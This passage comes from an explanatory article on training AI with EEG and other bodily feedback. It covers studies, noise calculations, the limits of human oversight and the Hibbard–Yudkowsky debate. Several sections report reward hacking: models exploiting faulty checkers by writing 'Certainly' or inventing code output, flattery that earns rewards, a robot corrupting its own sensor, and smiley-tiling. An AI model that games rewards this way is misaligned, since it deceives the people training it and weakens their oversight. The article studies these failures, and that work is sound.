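Harada and Oseki then used the decoder's choices to train GPT-2-large, a small and by now very old language model. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. DPO applies the same penalty as ordinary preference training, ln(1 + e^−(a − b)), but *a* and *b* now depend on the language model itself. For the preferred text,

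a = β × ln(probability now / probability before training)

and *b* is the same quantity for the rejected text. The constant β controls how strongly the model has to respond. Before training, both are zero and the penalty is 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training makes the preferred text twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, *a* is 0.35, *b* is −0.35 and the penalty falls to about 0.41. If the decoder had picked the wrong text, the same procedure would have made the worse text more likely.

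The researchers report that the model trained on EEG-based preferences did about as well as one trained on explicit human ratings, or slightly better. They had human ratings for only a few dozen of the sentences, so they based this comparison on 506 pairs, made by pairing each of 22 positive sentences with 23 others. That is very little data for detecting a difference between two training methods.

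They also trained a third model on the choices of the text-only decoder, and it performed comparably too. So the parity with human ratings doesn't show that the EEG contributed anything. If the decoder was as accurate on these 506 pairs as on the whole dataset, adding the EEG would have corrected only about 18 of them.

GPT-4o and a sentiment classifier judged the model's film reviews by how positive they were. In this task, called controlled sentiment generation, a more positive text counts as a better one by definition. In one test, the model had to continue a sceptical sentence asking whether anyone really needed a 77-minute film to make an obvious point. The trained model answered "Absolutely!" and praised the film. By this measure, that is an improvement, but an assistant that responded to a grant application in the same way would be useless. Harada and Oseki say it is unclear whether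 the method would work for more complex or open-ended tasks.

### Decoding the text instead of the reader

A decoder can predict preferences without detecting approval if the EEG reveals what the person is looking at. Suppose readers prefer the longer of two answers 60 per cent of the time. A decoder that uses the EEG only to pick the answer that took longer to read will be right 60 per cent of the time, and a company could mistake this for a weak signal of approval. Length is then a confound, a hidden third factor that affects both the EEG and the preference. Topic, familiar words and, for pictures, brightness or clutter could have the same effect.

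This problem could affect the film-review study because its EEG measurements cover the time the eyes rested on each word. People look longer at long and unusual words, so the measurements may contain information about the words as well as the reader's response to them. The decoder already had the text, which limits how much that information could add. But it had learned from at most five pairs per sentence, so it may have used the text poorly, and even a noisy copy of the same information in the EEG could have helped.

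Other researchers are trying to decode the stimulus on purpose. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) trains a program to identify which word someone is reading, using many recordings of one person reading fiction. Aristimunha (2026), in *Tracks & Data*, describes a 2026 contest for EEG software in which entrants must identify which picture a person was viewing, from a gallery that their programs have not seen before. As such programs improve, researchers will have to check more carefully that a decoder of approval isn't just recognising the stimulus and guessing what people usually think of it.

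One way to check whether an EEG decoder relies on the text alone is to compare readers who disagree. If two people read the same two answers and prefer opposite ones, a decoder that uses only the text will be right about one reader and wrong about the other. Its accuracy over many such pairs will be 50%, so any higher accuracy must come from information about the readers in the EEG. The film-review data don't allow this test because each sentence has the same label for every reader.

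A company should also compare its decoder with a good prediction from the text alone. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) predicts people's preferences between chatbot answers from their mouse and eye movements. For comparison, it also used two recent language models to predict the preferred answer from only the question and the answers.

For *VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, researchers recorded the EEG of 21 people while they compared pairs of answers from vision-language models, which can discuss pictures. As in the film-review study, real EEG predicted preferences better than noise did. But combining EEG with existing reward models did no better than using the reward models alone. The gain that Harada and Oseki found might likewise disappear if their text-only decoder were stronger.

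The same study gives some reason for hope, because the EEG was related more clearly to the preferences people expressed than to those an AI model had assigned to the same answers. There would be less reason to expect this difference if the recordings had reflected only the content of the answers. But the participants were deliberately comparing answers, so the result doesn't show that a headband could detect the preferences of someone who is simply reading.

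### Satisfaction with pictures

Zhang and colleagues asked people for their own opinions, which avoided one weakness of the film-review study. Ten healthy young adults each judged 130 computer-generated pictures in a single session of about an hour and a half. They read the prompt for five seconds, saw the picture beside it for three, and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. They judged each picture again straight away, and the researchers discarded the trials where the two answers differed.

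The best decoder, an EEG foundation model called LaBraM, correctly classified 80.7 per cent of the remaining trials (guessing would give 50) and had an AUC of 0.88. A much simpler decoder reached 77.9 per cent, so the result doesn't depend on one elaborate network.

This result is far better than the price study's, in which frontal asymmetry hardly predicted changes in satisfaction. The decoder used 59 electrodes and many features of the signal instead of one index, and the task was easier. Many prompts asked for something the viewer could check, such as seven ice cubes and three coins, so "satisfied" often meant that the picture followed the instructions. Discarding the doubtful cases also raises accuracy, but a working interface couldn't do this because people will be unsure about some pictures.

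The researchers analysed the two seconds that ended 0.3 seconds before the button press, to exclude signals from the hand movement. They found that electrodes over the regions that control movement contributed least. Removing the frontal electrodes lowered accuracy most, to 75.9 per cent, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the role of the frontal lobes in judgement.

But the frontal electrodes are also the closest to the eyes. Someone counting coins to check a picture moves her eyes differently from someone who sees at once that it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe how they filtered the recordings but mention no step for removing eye activity, so the decoder may have relied partly on how people inspected the pictures.

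The decoder could also have been detecting features of the pictures rather than viewers' reactions to them. Zhang and colleagues chose prompts of similar complexity to reduce this risk, but failed pictures may still share visible features, such as garbled lettering. Because every viewer gave their own verdicts, they could have looked for pictures that divided opinion and tested whether the decoder agreed with each viewer about them, but they do not report such a test.

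They also don't show that the decoder would work on another day, since each person came only once. They acknowledge that it performs much worse for people it hasn't been calibrated on. This is a particular problem for the people they want to help, who have conditions such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the ability to move and speak. None of the ten participants had such a condition. The software also counts back from a button press to find the right two seconds, so the interface would have to find them in some other way for someone who can't press a button.

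### What the brain signal added to the pictures

The system uses the decoder's output only to decide whether to try again. The AI model that rewrites the prompt receives the picture and the original prompt, but no information from the EEG about what to change. Five people judged pictures from seven image generators before and after this process, and their satisfaction rose for every generator.

Part of such a rise could come from selection. If the decoder is right 80 per cent of the time, it rejects most bad pictures and keeps most good ones, so the final picture is more likely to be good even if the rewriting achieves nothing. Suppose every new picture has the same chance of satisfying the viewer as the first one did, and the system keeps the sixth picture if the decoder rejects five in a row. The last column of this table gives the success rate that selection alone would then produce:

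| Image generator | First picture | After the loop | Selection alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3% | 28% | 10% |
| Wanx-v1 | 7% | 18% | 18% |
| Qwen-image-plus | 39% | 80% | 70% |
| GPT-4o Image | 65% | 92% | 88% |

On these assumptions, an 80 per cent accurate decoder could account for much of the improvement with the better generators, which supports the interface. It could not account for most of the improvement with Stable Diffusion XL, so the rewriting must have helped there. The assumptions overstate the effect of selection, because a generator that fails on a prompt once will often fail on it again.

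The experiment can't separate the two effects because no version of the loop ran without EEG. Zhang and colleagues argue that the steady rise over five rounds shows that the brain signal guides the improvement. But a model that compares each picture with the prompt and fixes the mismatches should also produce a steady rise with no one watching. For comparison, they could have run the loop for a fixed number of rounds, or stopped it based on an automated score of how well the picture matched its prompt. The success rates are also uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. Its main results put the three commercial generators at 92 to 95 per cent after the loop, but an appendix puts the strongest commercial models at only about 70 to 75 per cent.

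A decoder that is right four times out of five could still be valuable to someone who can't communicate in any other way, since she would lose little if it sometimes rejected a good picture. A company that used the same decoder to train its image generator for everyone would have to worry far more about patterns in the decoder's errors.

### Adding brain signals to ordinary ratings

Donoso cites the picture experiment as possible early evidence for a much more ambitious plan. In "reinforcement learning from human brain", the people who rate an AI model's answers would have their brain activity recorded at the same time, and the recording would supplement their ratings instead of replacing them. Donoso gives a formula for the quantity that training would increase, which in simplified form is

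total reward = r + α × B − β × ln(p/p₀)

Here *r* is the score from an ordinary reward model, and *B* is a number derived from brain activity related to value. The model's probability of giving the answer is *p* now and was *p₀* before this stage of training, so the last term discourages it from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The weights α and β set the influence of the brain signal and the last term, respectively.

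Suppose the reward model gives a correct but dull answer 1.0 and an entertaining, slightly wrong one 0.8, and the brain signal is 0.2 for the dull answer and 0.8 for the entertaining one. If α is 0.5 and the restraint is equal for both, the totals are 1.1 and 1.2, so training favours the wrong answer. If α were below a third, the correct answer would score higher. The right value of α depends on how well the brain signal agrees with considered judgement, which can't be worked out from the formula.

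The signals that Donoso considers most relevant come from regions such as the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the inner lower surface of the frontal lobes. Recording them well would require raters to lie still in an fMRI scanner. Donoso expects that adding EEG to a rating session would raise its cost only slightly, but EEG measures these regions poorly, so this cheaper version of the plan would have to rely on other signals.

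Some versions would penalize answers that provoke signs of negative feeling. This might discourage insults, but it would also penalize an answer that correctly tells someone her business is failing. Donoso suggests using signs of confidence to decide how much weight each rating gets, which is safer because the rating would still determine which answer wins. However, this would give extra weight to raters who are confidently wrong, and a company could instead ask raters how sure they are.

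Training also produces far more answers than anyone could read in a scanner. Donoso proposes training another program to predict the brain signal for new answers. Its only input would be the question and the answer, so by design its predictions would be based on the text and not on brain activity. It could be useful if it had learned how people respond, but it would also reproduce any confound in the original recordings.

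Donoso's paper is theoretical and does not test its method. It does borrow a good standard from Mineault and colleagues for deciding when a test would be worthwhile. Brain data are useful either when they cost less than behavioural data or when behaviour can't reveal the information. Most users can choose the better of two answers with a click, so the case for using EEG with them depends on showing that it contains something about their judgement that they can't or won't express. The second condition is much easier to meet for people who cannot move or speak.

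### Rewarding a model throughout a conversation

Reinforcement learning from brain feedback, another approach proposed in 2026, would reward a language model for its moment-to-moment effect on the listener. Software would first learn to estimate a person's mental state from EEG. The model's reward would then combine how well it predicts that state, how well its words suit the listener, and how well it serves the application's goal, such as teaching. Advocates of the approach describe the EEG part of this reward as continuous, involuntary and noisy.

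A continuous signal could help with long answers, since it might show that a reader became confused at the third sentence. It still couldn't show that she had missed a wrong dose. Confusion isn't always a fault in the answer either, because students often have to be confused before they understand.

The proposal includes a prototype and a plan for preregistered tests, but its central claims remain hypotheses. One is that a model trained this way would keep its communication skills when nobody is wearing a headset, so a few volunteers could improve the assistant for everyone. It is also unclear where empathy would end and persuasion begin, since a model that learns to predict how each phrase will affect a listener could use that skill to sell her something as well as to explain it.

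### Brain signals in robot training data

Companies have begun to collect brain signals for training AI, but so far for robots rather than chatbots. Encord, which produces training data, is working with the German neurotechnology company Zander Labs in a warehouse in San Leandro, California. The Ukrainian news report *Мозкові хвилі стали наступним кроком до фізичного ШІ* (Сизов, 2026) describes a worker pulling blocks from a Jenga tower while a headset records what he sees and his brain activity. The software looks for signs of error, intention and surprise.

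The worker in this trial is doing the task himself, so a sign of error in his EEG would reflect his own mistake rather than his disapproval of a robot. Developers could still use that sign to label the moments when something went wrong, without needing the EEG to measure approval. Lukas Gehrke, the neuroscientist who leads the work at Zander Labs, also suggests that the amount of brain activity during a task could indicate when a robot should use its most powerful model, which wouldn't require a measure of approval either.

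Zander Labs is more ambitious in its marketing. In *Aligned Machines*, it promises to turn human cognition into "data, rewards, and signals" for machines, including personal AI. The company says in a press release that its technology can detect states including workload, focus, intention and the recognition of errors. A high workload could mean that an answer is badly written or that it is worth thinking about, so a company would have to find out which before using workload as a reward.

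Encord describes the work as a trial run. According to Сизов, it plans to build a first dataset with brain-wave labels and test whether it improves customers' robot models before deciding whether to expand. Neither company appears to have published results by early December 2026, and there is no public evidence of how well the labels work for new workers or on new days. In October, Encord (2026) released a large open dataset called EMG-1, but it contains recordings of muscle signals rather than brain waves.

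*脑电波会成为物理AI的下一个突破口吗？* (钟, 2026), a Chinese report on the same warehouse visit, gives an estimate by Encord's head of robot learning that densely labelled data are worth 100 times as much as ordinary video from a worker's camera and cost 20 times as much. The estimate concerns detailed descriptions of physical actions, such as a right hand tightening a bolt, not brain signals.

Encord could test what the EEG adds by training one robot model on the video and movement data alone and another on the same data with brain-wave labels. A wobbling tower is visible on camera, and a worker who notices it will probably stop or pull back his hand. If software can recognise the mistake from those movements, the headset may be unnecessary. The headset would be more useful if it revealed that the worker had noticed a problem before his hands or the tower showed any sign of it.

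## Calculations on noisy rewards and missed errors

How much harm a wrong reading does depends on why it is wrong. A simple model separates the causes:

reading = offset + gain × approval + noise

The offset is a person's usual level on the marker. The gain is how far their reading moves for each unit of approval, and the noise is whatever else changes between readings. More data removes some of these errors, but others remain until the company learns more about each user.

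### How many readings it takes

Random noise is the easiest error to deal with, because averaging enough readings cancels it out. In the price study, *Frontal alpha asymmetry and instructed satisfaction-rating changes after price presentation*, asymmetry distinguished upward from downward rating changes with an AUC of 0.538. Suppose that it distinguished better answers from worse ones equally well, that the readings for each followed bell curves of equal width, and that the errors were independent.

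A pair of readings ranks two answers correctly when the reading for the better answer minus the reading for the worse one is positive. This happens 53.8 per cent of the time if the average difference is 0.0954 of its standard deviation. Averaging *n* readings of each answer leaves the average difference unchanged but divides its standard deviation by √n, so the ratio of the average to the standard deviation becomes 0.0954 × √n. This ratio has to reach 1.2816 to rank the answers correctly nine times in ten, so √n must be 1.2816/0.0954, or about 13.4, and *n* is about 180.

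That makes 360 readings to compare two answers, and more may be needed. If the true AUC is 0.564, the top of the study's interval, about 63 readings of each answer would be enough. If it is 0.5, no number is enough, and if it is below 0.5, more readings make the ranking worse.

Better decoders need far fewer. In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, a program looked for ErrPs in people watching devices move, and it classified single events correctly 73 to 74 per cent of the time on average. That corresponds to an AUC of about 0.81 if the program recognised errors and correct moves equally well. Its accuracy stayed about the same as the devices made fewer errors, which eases the worry that live watchers' signals would fade during training. In *A human-in-the-loop approach for enhancing mobile robot navigation*, which used EEG to help a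 robot with obstacles its sensors missed, the average AUC for ten people was 0.73 on the training data but only 0.59 on the test data.

| Decoder | AUC | Readings of each answer needed |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry in the price study | 0.538 | about 180 |
| Robot navigation, average person | 0.59 | about 32 |
| Robot navigation, best person | 0.72 | about 5 |
| ErrPs while watching a device | 0.81 | about 2 |
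| Satisfaction with pictures (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.88 | 1 or 2 |

These decoders detect different things, so the table shows how much averaging each would need, not how well each measures approval.

The assumption of independent errors matters a great deal. If the errors in any two readings of the same answer have a correlation of ρ, then *n* readings are worth only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.05, even an unlimited number of readings is worth no more than 20 independent ones, and the price-study decoder would rank two answers correctly at most about 67 per cent of the time. Such correlations can be large in practice. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, cites a finding that the votes of nine leading AI judges are together equivalent to only about two independent votes.

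A company with a million users could still collect 180 readings in minutes, and a reward model could pool reactions to different answers that share a feature, such as a friendly opening. Adapting an assistant to one person is much harder, because someone who reads 20 answers a day would need 18 days to provide the 360 readings for a single comparison.

### Different offsets

If the same person reads both answers under the same conditions, subtracting one measurement from the other removes her offset and leaves gain × (difference in approval) + noise. If two people each read one answer, the difference between their offsets remains.

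Whether more data helps then depends on how the answers reach the readers. If the company assigns answers at random, the offsets act as extra noise. Offsets with twice the standard deviation of the existing noise would multiply the variance of each reading by five, so the company would need 900 readings instead of 180. But if users choose what to ask, as in the earlier example of poems and tax advice, people with high offsets may keep getting the same kind of answer, in which case collecting more readings would not remove the error.

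A company could instead set a separate cut-off for each person. *Explaining Deep EEG Emotion Classifiers with Central Counterfactuals* (2026) shows how accurate this could be at best for one EEG emotion decoder. The researchers picked the cut-off that worked best on each participant's own 18 labelled trials. Average accuracy for valence, with pleasant and unpleasant trials weighted equally, was 65.3 per cent.

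Even that figure overstates the decoder's accuracy, because the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing the labels. Random numbers would score about 62 per cent by this method if each person had nine trials of each kind, and more if the split were uneven, as it was for many participants. With the offsets corrected perfectly, the decoder therefore seems to have found little sign of emotion.

### Different gains and the price of calibration

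People whose readings change more with approval have more influence on a pooled reward. Suppose one person's score rises by 0.09 for each unit of approval, and two other people's scores each rise by 0.03. If the first person prefers answer A by one unit and the other two prefer answer B by one unit, A gets 0.09 and B gets 0.06, so the pooled reward favors A even though two of the three people prefer B.

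Dividing each person's scores by her own standard deviation does not equalize the readers' influence when most of the variation is noise. If the noise level is 0.5, about the same as in the price study, and approval varies by one unit, the standard deviation is 0.508 for the first reader's scores and 0.501 for each of the others'. After the division, the first reader still has nearly three times as much influence as each of the others.

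A gain with the opposite sign is worse because it reverses a person's feedback, as may happen with left-handers' frontal asymmetry. One of the ten people in the robot-navigation study had a test AUC of 0.45, which could be due to a reversed response or chance. A company would need more data from that person to find out which.

Calibration means collecting explicit judgements from a person along with her readings, then using both to estimate her offset and gain. With the price-study decoder, even getting the sign of the gain right nine times in ten would take 180 readings of answers she says she prefers and 180 of answers she doesn't. To estimate the size of the gain with a standard error of 25 per cent, the company would need about 1,750 of each. It would then have 3,500 explicit ratings from her and little need for the headband. With a decoder as good as the ErrP one, about 20 of each would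 be enough, which is reasonable if the calibration lasts.

A less demanding method starts with the average user's gain and adjusts it as each person's data come in. This suits typical users, but if someone's gain is reversed, the estimate starts with the wrong sign and may keep it for a long time.

### When the error depends on the answer

The model so far omits the most damaging error, which comes from the answer itself. Suppose a company compares how often two answers are read as approved, and the figure is 60 per cent for a correct but blunt answer and 70 per cent for a pleasing but wrong one.

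With ten readings of each, the wrong answer comes out ahead about 68 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. With 100 readings this rises to about 93 per cent, and with 1,000 the chance that the wrong answer doesn't come out ahead is about one in a million. Collecting more readings therefore makes the error more likely. Calibrating against her explicit judgements doesn't help either if she gives them at the same moment as the readings, because she is also enjoying the wrong answer when she rates it.

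Researchers have studied this problem closely in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, for example by running the code a model has written. These checkers make mistakes as well. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what happens when the mistakes are random. Their result depends on one number:

J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

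In a common form of RLVR, the model writes several answers to the same question and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. A checker that accepts some wrong answers adds the same amount to the expected reward of every answer. The comparison cancels that amount and leaves J, the expected reward of a right answer minus that of a wrong one. If J is above zero, wrong answers become rarer. If it is zero, training favors neither kind of answer, and if it is below zero, wrong answers spread until they dominate. In the example of the blunt answer, J is 0.60 − 0.70, or −0.10, so training would make wrong answers more common.

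For a yes-or-no marker, J equals 2 × AUC − 1, so an AUC of 0.538 gives a J of 0.076. In theory, that is enough for learning if training is unlimited, but the signal is about a thirteenth as strong as a perfect checker's. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' coding experiments, models trained with a J of 0.3 scored 14.6 to 16.0, compared with 20.8 for those trained with an accurate checker.

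Models can tolerate a good deal of random noise in their rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to program while flipping all the test results for a group of answers with probability *p*, which shrinks the expected signal to 1 − 2*p* of its full size. When *p* was 20 per cent, the score was within one percentage point of the clean result, and at 30 per cent it was within about two, although the uncertainty allows somewhat larger losses. It dropped substantially once *p* reached 40 per cent. Flipping the results for individual answers seemed to do more harm than flipping whole groups, and misread bodily reactions would mostly resemble individual flips. Tolerance also varies with the model and the task. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that one model tolerated 70 per cent wrong labels in mathematics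 and science but got worse on graph problems when 50 per cent were wrong.

Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time, so no answer was reliably misjudged. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do sums with decimals, using a checker with errors that the model could learn to exploit. When the checker also accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with that word. It still mostly calculated correctly, but it stopped improving too early. When the accepted word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text and invent the output, and its accuracy fell to almost zero.

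The error rate at the start of training gave little warning, because the model rarely used the trigger at first. When the checker instead wrongly rejected correct answers in a particular format, the model stopped using that format and reached nearly its usual accuracy, though later in training. Gupta and Joshi conclude that, in general, the structure of errors matters more than their rate. They also mention that the model in these experiments did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

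A joke or a compliment could work like one of these triggers for a bodily marker. Whether the assistant learns to exploit this in training depends on how often it already uses jokes or compliments and how much more reward they earn than other answers. The company couldn't detect the problem by watching the reward, because average reward can rise while performance on the intended task falls, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains.

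### What a second point of view adds

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn the true reward if the reward it observes is sometimes false. In one of their examples, a household robot gets the highest possible reward by staying under the shower, because the water damages its sensor.

They proved that no strategy is safe without some limit on how the observed rewards can be wrong. If every situation has a true reward between 0 and 1, we can imagine a mirror world in which a reward of *r* becomes 1 − r. The sensor in the mirror world is wrong in a way that makes the observed rewards the same as in the original, so the agent behaves the same in both worlds. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. Even when only a couple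 of situations have false rewards, an agent that tries to allow for this can do almost as badly as possible if it can't tell which situations they are.

Learning becomes possible when the agent can observe the value of one situation from other situations. If at most *q* of these other situations give false values, the agent can find the true value by observing from one known to be safe, or by taking a majority vote among more than 2*q*. For example, if at most two give false values, a vote among five is enough, because at least three will be correct and agree.

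Bodily reactions provide evidence about an answer only from within the conversation that produced it. For the woman with the grant application, the funder's decision, a colleague's review or her own opinion three weeks later would each provide evidence from outside that conversation. Adding five more readers who enjoy flattery would not help, because the same praise would mislead them all. Everitt and colleagues think their result applies better to faulty sensors than to people who consistently misjudge.

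They also consider limiting the damage without new information by choosing at random among the high-scoring options instead of always taking the highest. Suppose 200 good answers and ten flattering tricks all score well, but the tricks score best. An assistant that takes the top score always flatters, while one that picks at random among the 210 does so about 5 per cent of the time. The method depends on good answers being much more common than tricks.

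A company could also mix in some reliable rewards. In *MemReward* (2026), a fifth of the rewards were true labels and a program predicted the rest. Training tolerated random flips in the predictions, which *MemReward* attributes partly to the true labels. Considered judgements could supplement a noisy bodily signal in the same way. But the experiment tested only random errors, so it doesn't show that reliable rewards for a fifth of the data would be enough to counter a consistent preference for flattery.

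### Alarms about rare mistakes

Oversight has the added difficulty that bad outputs may be rare, which would make most alarms false. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are bad, a marker with 80 per cent sensitivity raises an alarm for 80 of them. With 80 per cent specificity, it also raises an alarm for 1,980 of the 9,900 good outputs. Only 80 of the 2,060 alarms, about 4 per cent, are real. If the assistant improves until one output in a thousand is bad, the share of alarms that are real falls to 0.4 per cent.

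With so many false alarms, the marker is unusable for a system that stops at every alarm, but it may be quite useful for choosing what to review. Checking the 2,060 flagged outputs would find 80 per cent of all the bad outputs, whereas checking the same number at random would find about 21 per cent. For half of the alarms to be real at the same sensitivity, the marker would need a specificity of 99.2 per cent.

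Requiring two watchers to react would raise the share of alarms that are real to about 14 per cent, but it would lower sensitivity to 64 per cent. These figures assume that the watchers' errors are independent, but if a mistake is hard to see, both will probably miss it.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

The 80 per cent sensitivity assumes that the watcher notices every bad output, but a marker of noticed errors can't reliably detect the ones she misses. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI systems that assess teaching videos, planted errors among the systems' judgements and asked experts to check them. The experts caught 44 per cent of the errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct judgements.

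If a watcher noticed 44 per cent of bad outputs and the marker detected 80 per cent of those, it would catch 35 per cent of all bad outputs. It would also flag another 11 per cent by chance, for a total of 46 per cent. In the example above, the share of alarms that fall on bad outputs would drop from 4 to 2.3 per cent.

The errors people miss are often important. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked with a programming agent that sometimes produced code with silent defects, while researchers recorded their gaze and physiological signals. Many missed the defects while feeling highly confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) likewise found that people missed small but impactful errors when they read a record of an agent's steps. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. A marker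 of calm or satisfaction would have registered that confidence as approval.

Participants in *Error-related negativity and error awareness in a Go/No-go task* reported noticing 81 per cent of their own slips in a simple task. A decoder could miss some of the errors people notice if it relies on the error-related negativity (ERN), an early brain response to mistakes. Dumsky, Maier and colleagues found in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* that people can become aware of an error without an ERN, and that awareness goes with a later response, the error positivity. Both studies concern people's own mistakes, so the results may not hold when people watch a machine.

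People are more likely to miss a target because it is rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 per cent of targets when targets appeared in half of the trials and 30 per cent when they appeared in one trial in a hundred. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most such misses to drifting attention. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, point out that targets are even rarer in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, where they appear in well under 1 per cent of cases.

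A company that tested its marker in a laboratory where half the outputs were bad would therefore overestimate how well the marker works on a good assistant. As the assistant improves, the watcher is likely to miss a larger share of its remaining errors.

Fatigue affects both the watcher's attention and her brain's response. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* reports that in the second half of a long task, people detected signals less well and their P3b, a component of the P300, became smaller. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained Attention is Associated with Error Processing Impairment*, found that the ERN shrank in people who had done an extra hour of a vigilance test. These losses multiply, because the marker can detect only the errors that the watcher notices. If she notices 70 per cent of errors early in a shift and the marker detects 80 per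 cent of those, it catches 56 per cent of all errors. If the figures later fall to 60 and 65 per cent, it catches 39 per cent.

### Button presses are noisy too

People who oversee AI by clicking also struggle to stay attentive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which users of its programming agent stop paying close attention to the actions they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

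The vendor blog Hyrax reports a more revealing test by Anthropic, in which people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while an automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent. People blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They also rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read some things properly. Physiological signals might help without measuring approval. For example, if eye tracking showed that someone had approved a command without reading it, the software could ask them to read it.

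Ratings that people give for training are less careless but still far from consistent:

| Who compared pairs of answers | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Experts judging research reports | 71.4% |
| People judging emotional-support replies | 79.5% |
| People judging general answers | nearly 80% |
| The same people, three days later | 68.0% |

The first figure, from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), is based on 5,651 comparisons, each judged by three experts, who agreed more about law than about art. The second comes from *HEART* (2026) and the third from *TaP* (2025), which gives 60 to 75 per cent as the range for comparison. The last, from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), covers only ten people and 75 comparisons. They agreed with themselves 73.9 per cent of the time when they had strongly preferred one answer and 58.6 per cent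 when they had slightly preferred it.

Ratings also contain bias. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that one rater gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. In a dataset about harmful requests, the less consistent raters judged requests about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests. So a company can't assume the headband is wrong whenever its reading differs from a click.

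Clicks are still much stronger evidence than frontal asymmetry. Two raters who are each right about 83 per cent of the time agree 71.4 per cent of the time, assuming that one answer in each pair is really better and that the raters err independently. The price-study decoder would need about 98 readings of each answer to be as accurate as one such click.

Combining clicks with asymmetry would hardly help. The odds that a click is right are about 4.9 to 1, and a marker as weak as asymmetry should almost never outweigh it, so accuracy would stay at 83 per cent. A marker with an AUC of 0.81 and errors independent of the clicks' errors would raise accuracy to about 88 per cent, but a decoder trained to predict clicks may repeat their mistakes.

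A weak signal is most useful when the click is missing or hesitant, or when the click rates a whole answer and the company wants to know which sentence prompted it. The signal must also provide information that software can't predict from the text. In *HEART*, AI judges agreed with people 78.7 per cent of the time without physiological measurements, almost as often as people agreed with one another. When the judges disagreed with people, they were more likely to favour warm but generic replies. Relying on a marker of momentary pleasure might well lead to the same error.

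## What happens when a system is trained to win approval

A system trained to raise a marker can learn to exploit the marker's errors. People debated the possible consequences long before anyone could test this on a chatbot.

### A machine rewarded for happy faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make very capable machines safe. He thought that laws for robots would always be ambiguous, so he wanted to give machines something like love for people instead. Developers would first teach a fairly simple machine to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability permanently into a more capable machine as its source of reward, so that it learned to do whatever made people happy. Hibbard already saw that a machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy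 people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, objected on a mailing list in 2003 that the machine could meet its goal with a euphoric drug or an enormous number of microscopic mannequins. He said the design would seem to work until the machine was powerful enough to make the mannequins. Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent machine would learn what happiness depends on, such as family, friends, freedom and meaningful work. He compared this to his own marriage, where he finds the sound of happiness in his wife's voice rewarding but never considers drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

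The comparison leaves out why a recording wouldn't be enough. Hibbard presumably wants his wife to be happy, and the sound is evidence that she is, whereas his machine would start with only the sound as its reward. He believed that simple rewards develop into richer values as a mind learns, the way a baby's response to milk and warmth grows into love for its mother. He said the same would happen in any truly intelligent machine, but didn't show how.

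He revised the design in 2004, in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*. The machine would now keep relearning how to recognise happiness, with people's agreement as the reward for getting it right. Long-term happiness would count for much more than immediate pleasure. People who died would continue to count as maximally unhappy, so the machine would gain nothing from their deaths.

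### Telling a smiley from a smile

In 2006, Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter in which he quoted the 2001 proposal and asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) answered that a superintelligent machine would recognise human expressions better than people do and "will certainly not be fooled". In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called the scenario contradictory, because it assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

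Yudkowsky (2006) replied that the machine is its program, so there is no separate machine to inspect the program and hand it back if it does the wrong thing. In a second message (2006), he distinguished telling two things apart from putting them in the right category. Any program can tell a smiley from a photograph of a smiling person, because the images differ. But suppose developers train it with three smiles as examples of happiness, and with dogs, cats, boats and a car as examples of everything else. Both "smiling people" and "anything shaped like a smile" fit these examples, so they don't determine whether a smiley counts as happiness. Greater intelligence helps the machine tell smileys from people, but doesn't determine which it will pursue.

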